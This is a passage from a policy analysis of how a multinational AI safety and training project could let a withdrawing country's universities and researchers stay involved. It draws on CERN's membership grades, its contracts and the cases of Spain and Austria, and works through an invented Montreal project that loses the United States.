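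These are the closest existing examples, and they show that experts can keep assessing AI for an international body after their government has voted against it or withdrawn its support. But both groups review existing research. They don't train models or need secret weights, and their members can do much of the work from their own universities. Washington also had little reason to stop them, since their reports aren't binding.

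A project with secrets would be stricter about who could take part. Its members would want background checks, which usually rely on information from a person's own government. Once the United States had left, the remaining members might doubt whether an American engineer, however willing, could keep the project's secrets from Washington, or whether American law would allow it.

### An invented case: five countries lose the United States

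Suppose the United States, Britain, Canada, Germany and Japan run a joint AI project from Montreal that studies safety and trains its own models. In this invented example, the project spends $4 billion a year, half of it from the US government. Two-thirds of its computing power is in the United States, some at a national laboratory but most rented from an American company. Another American company lets the project test unreleased models and has placed the weights of an older model in Montreal. Of the project's 1,000 staff, 400 are American, half of them on loan from national laboratories.

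If the United States leaves under a tolerant government, it gives up its seat and stops its payments but lets everyone else carry on, including the laboratory, which continues under a separate agreement.

| Need | First day | After six months | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | US payments stop | Foundations and states give a little; the project cuts its plans | The other four pay more, or the project is much smaller |
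| Computing power | All of it still runs | Rentals continue if the project can afford them | More of it is in the four remaining countries |
| Model weights | The copy stays in Montreal | The copy is behind the newest models | It is useful only for basic research, unless the company has sent newer ones |
| Staff | Nearly all stay | Some loans from the laboratory end | Americans still take part but lead few teams |
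| Data | Existing copies stay | Companies sell or share more by contract | The same, at market prices |
| Testing | Continues | Continues | Continues if the company still learns from it |

Money is the biggest immediate loss even in this case. The missing $2 billion a year is more than a hundred times what Bloomberg's foundation gave the UN climate secretariat in the first eight months of 2026. Because the project has to pay for rented computing, it would soon lose part of the American computing power too, even if no one in Washington forbade it.

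A hostile government wants the project to fail, or at least wants no American technology in it.

| Need | First day | After six months | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | US payments stop | Donors hesitate for fear of reprisals | The other four pay for a smaller project |
| Computing power | The laboratory disconnects the project | The company has ended the rental; new chips need licences | The four rely on their own data centres, with fewer American chips |
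| Model weights | The copy stays in Montreal, but Washington wants it deleted | No newer models arrive | The project uses published models and its own |
| Staff | 200 laboratory employees go home | Other Americans need licences for sensitive work, and many leave | The few who remain have moved abroad or changed employer |
| Data | Existing copies stay | No new material comes from American companies | The four have replaced what they could |
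| Testing | The company suspends it at the government's request | The project can test only models that are on sale or published | The same, unless the two governments reach a deal |

The remaining members would be seriously short of computing power. According to figures in Abecassis and colleagues, known AI computing capacity in October 2025 was equivalent to 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips in the United States and only 79,000 in the other six members of the G7 combined. If the five countries had pooled everything in that count, the American departure would have removed at least 93% of it. Planned European data centres, some with more than 100,000 chips each, would narrow the gap, but the plans depend on American companies continuing to sell the chips.

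The loss would grow over time. On the growth rates those authors use, the cost of the leading cluster has been growing 1.9-fold a year and the cost of the leading training run 2.4-fold. If both trends continued, four years after the withdrawal a leading cluster would cost 13 times as much and a leading training run 33 times as much, so a project that had only kept its old budget would no longer be close to the leading projects.

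However, Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of training a model of fixed ability falls about tenfold every two years, or a hundredfold in four. At that rate, after four years the four countries could rebuild the model they had lost access to for about a hundredth of its original cost. That might be good enough for research into how models work, but it would be poor preparation for a crisis caused by the newest systems.

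The hostile government would face pressure from abroad and at home. Germany and Japan make equipment and materials that chipmakers need, and Forethought imagines such countries threatening to withhold them. American companies would lobby against losing foreign customers. But the US government might also have influence beyond what it supplied. Suppose the five countries had agreed to limit AI development outside the joint project until the project was running with the United States in it. The United States could then keep those limits in force by staying away. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) identifies this danger in any agreement that can end only if a particular country is a member.

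The physical safeguards in Forethought's proposal are meant to prevent the United States from seizing the project, and they would do little to keep it running after an American exit. The model weights would be encrypted and divided among nine founding members, and six would have to agree before anyone could use them. If the United States left, it could not decrypt the weights alone, while the other eight members still could. Every founding member would also have a switch to disable the data centres. Canada could use it to stop the US government from using a data centre in Texas, but would not gain the use of that data centre itself.

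Personal trust might outlast all six needs. After four years, many of the Americans would still know the people in Montreal, and some would have stayed there, like the Russian physicists who found new employers to remain at CERN. If a new president wanted to return, these Americans could explain what the project had been doing, but they could not make up for four years in which American engineers had no part in its decisions.

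### When the leaver is a centralised state

How centralised a country is matters less than whether its companies and universities can refuse the government. Britain and France have no equivalent of California, which has a large budget and its own legal right to run its affairs. If either country left a joint project, few of its regional governments could take over even a small part of the work. Its universities and private companies could still continue, and could go to court if ministers tried to stop them. Ownership might matter too, since Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. If Britain left and the United States stayed, the project could keep dealing with the parent company.

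In a one-party state such as China, cities, companies and universities all depend on the same leadership, so a city can look like an independent partner without being one. For example, Shanghai's government organised the World Artificial Intelligence Conference there in July 2026 together with five national ministries and agencies. If the national government left a joint project, Shanghai would be most unlikely to stay in it against that government's wishes, and a company or university would run a grave risk by trying.

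Some contact might continue because the state wanted it to, as with the American seismic stations in Soviet Kazakhstan. A government could publicly leave an AI project and quietly tell one institute to keep attending the project's technical meetings. The other members might find that useful, particularly for warnings about accidents. But they should treat this contact as a channel to the government, which could close it or use it to collect information at any time.

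Published models would be the main exception. Chinese developers have released the weights of many of their models, and Abecassis and colleagues note that American start-ups increasingly use them. A joint project could keep studying and adapting its copies after China left, even if the Chinese government objected. But it would get no help from the developers, and it would not get the next version if the government decided to keep it in China.

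## Project rules that would let partial participation continue

A joint AI project could set rules for whether a university may stay after its country leaves, what the university's researchers may see, and how the country can return. The founders would do best to agree on these rules at the start, when none of them knows who will leave. The rules could not stop a government from recalling its laboratories or blocking its companies' exports. CERN's rules are a useful model because the laboratory has long worked with non-member countries.

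### How CERN grades participation

Only states and international organisations can hold a place in CERN's governing bodies, but universities and laboratories can join scientific collaborations through MOUs. The table shows what each status gives a country. The last column shows the number of registered CERN users at institutes in countries with that status at the end of 2024 (CERN, 2025).

| Country's status | Part in the CERN Council | What the country pays | Users |
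|---|---|---|---|
| Member state | One vote | A share based on national income | 7,704 |
| Associate member | May speak at most sessions, no vote | At least a tenth of a full contribution | 602 |
| Observer | May speak at some sessions, no vote | A "substantial" contribution to a major project | 2,330 |
| Cooperation agreement only | None | Its own teams' share of experiments | 1,770 |

The United States has never been a member, but its institutes had 2,101 of these users, more than those of any member state. Italy came next with 1,657. As an observer, the United States may attend Council discussions of the accelerator projects it helps fund. CERN (2010) had announced that it would phase out observer status for states, but the Council later kept it for countries that contribute enough to a project. The minimum for the current upgrade of CERN's largest accelerator is 25 million Swiss francs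 (Tsesmelis, 2019, *News from CERN International Relations*). The status expires when the project ends.

According to CERN's page on the United States, American physicists work at CERN under agreements with two federal agencies, the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation. So many of them work there that it is clear a country can do a lot without membership when its government supports and funds the work.

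### A status that belongs to the institution

At CERN, only states and international organisations can hold associate or observer status, so a university cannot hold either. The WHO outbreak network and the IPCC admit institutions in their own right, and a joint AI project could do the same on terms like those CERN gives its associates. A university, state computing centre or company would apply while its country was still a member. Once admitted, the institution could attend scientific meetings, speak and propose research, but not vote. It would keep this status until it gave it up or broke the rules, whatever its government did.

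CERN's 2025 agreement with Cyprus sensibly guards against freeloading. Cyprus pays a tenth of what it would owe as a full member, and the jobs and contracts it receives should not be worth more than it pays. If they are, CERN can stop considering Cypriot firms and job applicants until the balance recovers. An AI project could similarly limit the computing time an associate university uses to the value of what it contributes, including the staff and equipment it lends.

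The main weakness of such rules is that many institutions need their government's money to take part. CERN's own MOUs allow for this by letting a funding agency sign for an institute. A university whose federal grant had ended could keep its associate status but have nobody to send.

### Contracts that outlast membership

An AI project could copy the rules on equipment and knowledge in CERN's (2008) general conditions for experiments. An institute keeps ownership of the equipment it brings but must leave it available until the experiment is complete. If it contributes proprietary information, its partners receive an irrevocable licence to use that information in the experiment.

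In an AI project, such a clause would prevent a laboratory from removing chips it had lent halfway through a study. It would also prevent a company that had supplied an older model's weights from later withdrawing permission to study them. If the hypothetical Montreal project were told to delete its copy, the clause would give it contractual grounds to refuse.

CERN's arrangements for people are less suitable because a researcher's place depends on their home institution's, as scientists at most Russian institutes found in 2024. Visiting researchers stay on their home institution's payroll, with initial contracts of up to three years and extensions of up to five, according to CERN's *Documents for non-European citizens*. CERN (2024) defines the home institution as one with an MOU or equivalent agreement with the laboratory. An AI project could instead let each person's contract run to its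 end date, and pay the salary itself if the home institution had to stop paying.

It would also have to leave out a clause found in CERN's agreement with Cyprus. Once either side gives notice of ending the associate status, CERN may not make new commitments that last beyond the end of that status. This spares the other members from supporting a departed country's staff and suppliers, but ties start to weaken before the exit takes effect.

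No contract can override the law in a participant's home country. CERN's general conditions, which are legally binding although its memoranda of understanding are not, require institutes to obey export laws when they deliver or remove equipment. A promise of continued employment would protect an American engineer if the other members changed their minds, but not if the US government made the work illegal.

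### Open research and closed weights

CERN gives its users a contract, experiment data and access to the site. It also registers "external participants", who get a computer account and remote access to the data but cannot enter the site. Under a lighter arrangement, members of outside experiments in related fields can register as users for up to 30% of their working time, hold meetings at CERN and use basic computing services, provided the extra cost is trivial.

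A joint AI project could grade access by how much harm the material could do:

- Anyone could read its published safety research and use the tests and code released with it.
- Associate institutions could question its models remotely, while project staff logged what they asked.
- Only institutions in member states could handle the weights of advanced models, unpublished training methods or details of unrepaired security flaws.

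Under a rule agreed in advance, researchers would lose access to the closed material on the day their country left, but they would keep access to remote testing. Without such a rule, the project might shut them out completely because it had no time to decide what was safe.

CERN has an easier task because its *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) obliges it to make its results generally available, so most of what a visitor learns there will become public anyway. A study of how an AI model's safeguards fail, however, could help both the people who repair them and the people who want to defeat them. Cautious officials would probably move more and more of this research into the closed category, leaving outsiders with less important work. Ho and colleagues warn that an international safety project might itself struggle to get adequate access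 to models. Institutions from a country that had left would be the last to get access.

### Stated terms of return

CERN's convention doesn't reserve a place for a former member. Every existing member has to agree to admit a new one, and the new member makes a special contribution towards facilities the others have already paid for. The Council sets the amount by a two-thirds majority and uses the money to reduce the other members' contributions.

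Spain left CERN at the end of 1968 and in February 1982 applied to return. The Council agreed that June, and Spain became a member again in January 1983. It paid between 30% and 83% of its normal contribution during a six-year transition, according to Aguilar-Benitez's *Fifty Years of the IMFP and HEP in Spain (1973-2023)* (2023).

The same return would probably take longer now. CERN Bulletin's *Broader horizons ahead* explains that, under rules adopted in 2010, a country must spend at least two years as an associate before it can become a member. Chile applied to become an associate in August 2023, and CERN's *Council Resolution on the Admission of the Republic of Chile* (2025) followed 19 months later, although Chile had been cooperating with the laboratory since 2004. At that pace, a former member would need more than three and a half years to rejoin, which is most of a US presidential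 term.

The founders of an AI project could use their treaty to give former members a faster way to rejoin. For example, a former member could return within six years if two-thirds of the other members agreed. It would have to pay its share of what they had built in the meantime, accept their decisions and promise to stay for at least five years. If the United States had paid half of all costs before leaving the Montreal project, and the four remaining countries had since spent $3 billion on data centres, it would owe $1.5 billion on its return.

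The treaty could also let a government suspend its notice of withdrawal. According to CERN's *Spain quits*, Spain asked CERN for this in 1968 while it looked for a way to stay. It found none and confirmed its exit the following June, but the pause did CERN little harm.

A treaty can reserve a seat for a country that leaves, but the remaining members would still make decisions without it. They could also abolish the rule that reserves the seat. Amending CERN's convention requires acceptance by every member state, but a country that has left is no longer a member, so it would have to rely on at least one ally to refuse the change.

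### Limits on outside money

CERN's director-general can accept a gift only if its conditions are consistent with the organisation's purposes. That rule has recently become more important because, according to CERN, private donors have pledged €860 million towards a proposed new collider, the first time they have supported one of the laboratory's flagship projects. Briefly's *What a $1-billion pledge means for CERN's ambitious supercollider plans* puts the machine's likely cost at about 15 billion Swiss francs, so the pledges would cover roughly 5%. CERN's Council looks at the agreements with donors.

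An AI project would need stricter limits because some of its likely donors sell the systems it would test. It could cap each outside source, whether a company, a foundation or a US state, at 5% of the yearly budget. It could publish every gift and refuse any that came with a vote, early access to results or a say in which models to examine. Discounted computing should also count as a gift, valued at the difference between the market price and what the project paid.

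The cap would hurt most just after a large member left. With the Montreal project's budget of $4 billion, a 5% cap would limit each donor to $200 million, so replacing the missing American $2 billion would take ten donors giving the maximum. The members could raise the cap for a year or two, but they would then depend on a few donors when they were least able to refuse them.

### Would easier exits mean more of them?

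All these rules except the limits on money face the same objection. If a country's scientists and companies can stay involved, leaving costs less, and governments will leave more readily. The argument depends on four premises:

- The rules preserve some of what membership gave the country.
- This makes leaving less costly for people whose views matter to the government.
- Governments consider that cost before they leave.
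- The difference is large enough to change some decisions.

The rules are meant to preserve the benefits of participation after a government withdraws. The government gives up its vote and stops paying dues, whatever its universities keep. The rules mainly reduce what scientists and companies lose, which gives them less reason to protest the withdrawal.

At least one minister has used partial participation as an argument for withdrawal. On 7 May 2009 Austria's science minister, Johannes Hahn, proposed leaving CERN because membership took 70% of the money available for international research institutes. Hahn called the exit a "pause" and pointed out that some 30 states already worked with CERN without being members, according to AFP's *Austria to pull out of European CERN institute* (2009). The ministry also hoped to keep sending doctoral students there.

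Austrian physicists warned that they would become "second-class" citizens at CERN, Physics World reported. More than 20,000 people signed a petition within a week, and on 18 May the chancellor, Werner Faymann, stopped the planned withdrawal, according to Physics Today's *Austria averts CERN withdrawal* (2009). The protest might have been smaller if Austrian institutes had already been guaranteed a status at CERN.

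But the government had other reasons to stay. Faymann argued that leaving would harm the country's international reputation, according to US Embassy in Vienna's *Austrian Government Scraps Plan to Leave CERN* (2009). An earlier cable, US Embassy in Vienna's *Austrian Scientists Rally Against Proposed CERN Withdrawal* (2009), cited a warning from CERN's finance manager that staff benefits and other commitments would cost Austria as much as several years' contributions. Rules that protected scientists would not have removed either reason.

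Spain's departure from CERN is evidence against the objection, because the prospect of harm to its physicists did not prevent it. They had no guaranteed status in 1968 and protested vigorously, according to CERN Courier, but the government left after asking to pay half its contribution for five years. Some doctoral students stayed at CERN or moved to other laboratories, and the small team in Madrid survived largely because a group at CERN supported it.

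No member state has left CERN since then either, even though outsiders can do a great deal of work there. This is moderately good evidence that allowing partial participation does not cause many members to leave. But CERN's members still have advantages over outsiders, including better access to jobs and contracts. An AI project that gave outsiders nearly everything members get might have more trouble keeping its members.

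Good access without membership seems to discourage countries from joining. The main purpose of the 2010 reform was to persuade states already taking part in CERN's research to become members or associates. Nine years later, Tsesmelis reported, the Council was still telling managers to press countries with many users to pay a "fair share".

The objection also applies better to some governments than to others. A government that leaves to save money may be glad that its universities can stay. One that rejects the project itself may see their presence as defiance, as the US health department did when states joined the WHO outbreak network. A third wants a better deal and uses withdrawal as a threat, which von Borzyskowski and Vabulas consider the usual motive. Ties that survive withdrawal would make that threat more believable, so the project might have to offer discounts to countries that never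 leave.

The best response is to penalize the withdrawing government while sparing its scientists. The government should immediately lose its vote, its claim to contracts and its access to closed material. It should still owe the contributions it had promised, and it should have to pay to rejoin. A ministry hoping to save its yearly dues by withdrawing would then have to weigh that saving against a large future bill. This works poorly on a government that never expects to return.

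Even if the rules caused some exits, they could be worth having. Suppose the largest member has a 2% chance of leaving in any year, and the rules raise it to 3%. Over ten years, the chance of an exit rises from 18% to 26%. If the rules prevent 30% of the loss from an exit, the expected loss is about the same with or without them. On these invented numbers, a project should adopt the rules only if they prevent more than 30% of the loss or raise the yearly chance of an exit to less than 3%.

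### Information without obligations

A hostile government could leave, escape any limits on its own AI development, and still learn from the researchers who stayed. Graded access is the main defence. Such a government would get no more from published research than other outsiders do, but it might learn through remote testing what the project's models can do and where they are weak. The project could require associate institutions to share their own findings in return, and suspend any that did not.

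An AI project could also hire people from a departed country directly before letting them do sensitive work. CERN's convention forbids its staff to take instructions from any government, whereas visiting researchers are still paid by their home institutions. Direct employment would end their home employer's power over them, but their government could still threaten their families or order them to hand over what they knew. The closed material should therefore stay closed to institutions in a country that has left, even if some excellent researchers lose access.

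### Who gets the vacant work?

The remaining members may not want to keep a place free, because they will be paying more and can reasonably expect their own laboratories to take over the leadership posts, contracts and data centres. EU firms took the advisory seats that Swiss companies had lost, and nobody was obliged to give them back.

The project could have a rule that existing teams finish the work they started. It could also fill vacant leadership posts for three years at a time, so that a returning country could compete for them. Neither rule would restore the influence that country lost while it was out. Removing a German team that had run a programme well, for example, just to make room for Americans would be unfair and probably bad for the research.

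A six-year limit on the promise to readmit a country that leaves is a reasonable compromise. During that time, the remaining members would know what they were obliged to offer the former partner and could plan their spending around it. After that, they could give its seat to another country, and the former partner would have to apply like any new member.
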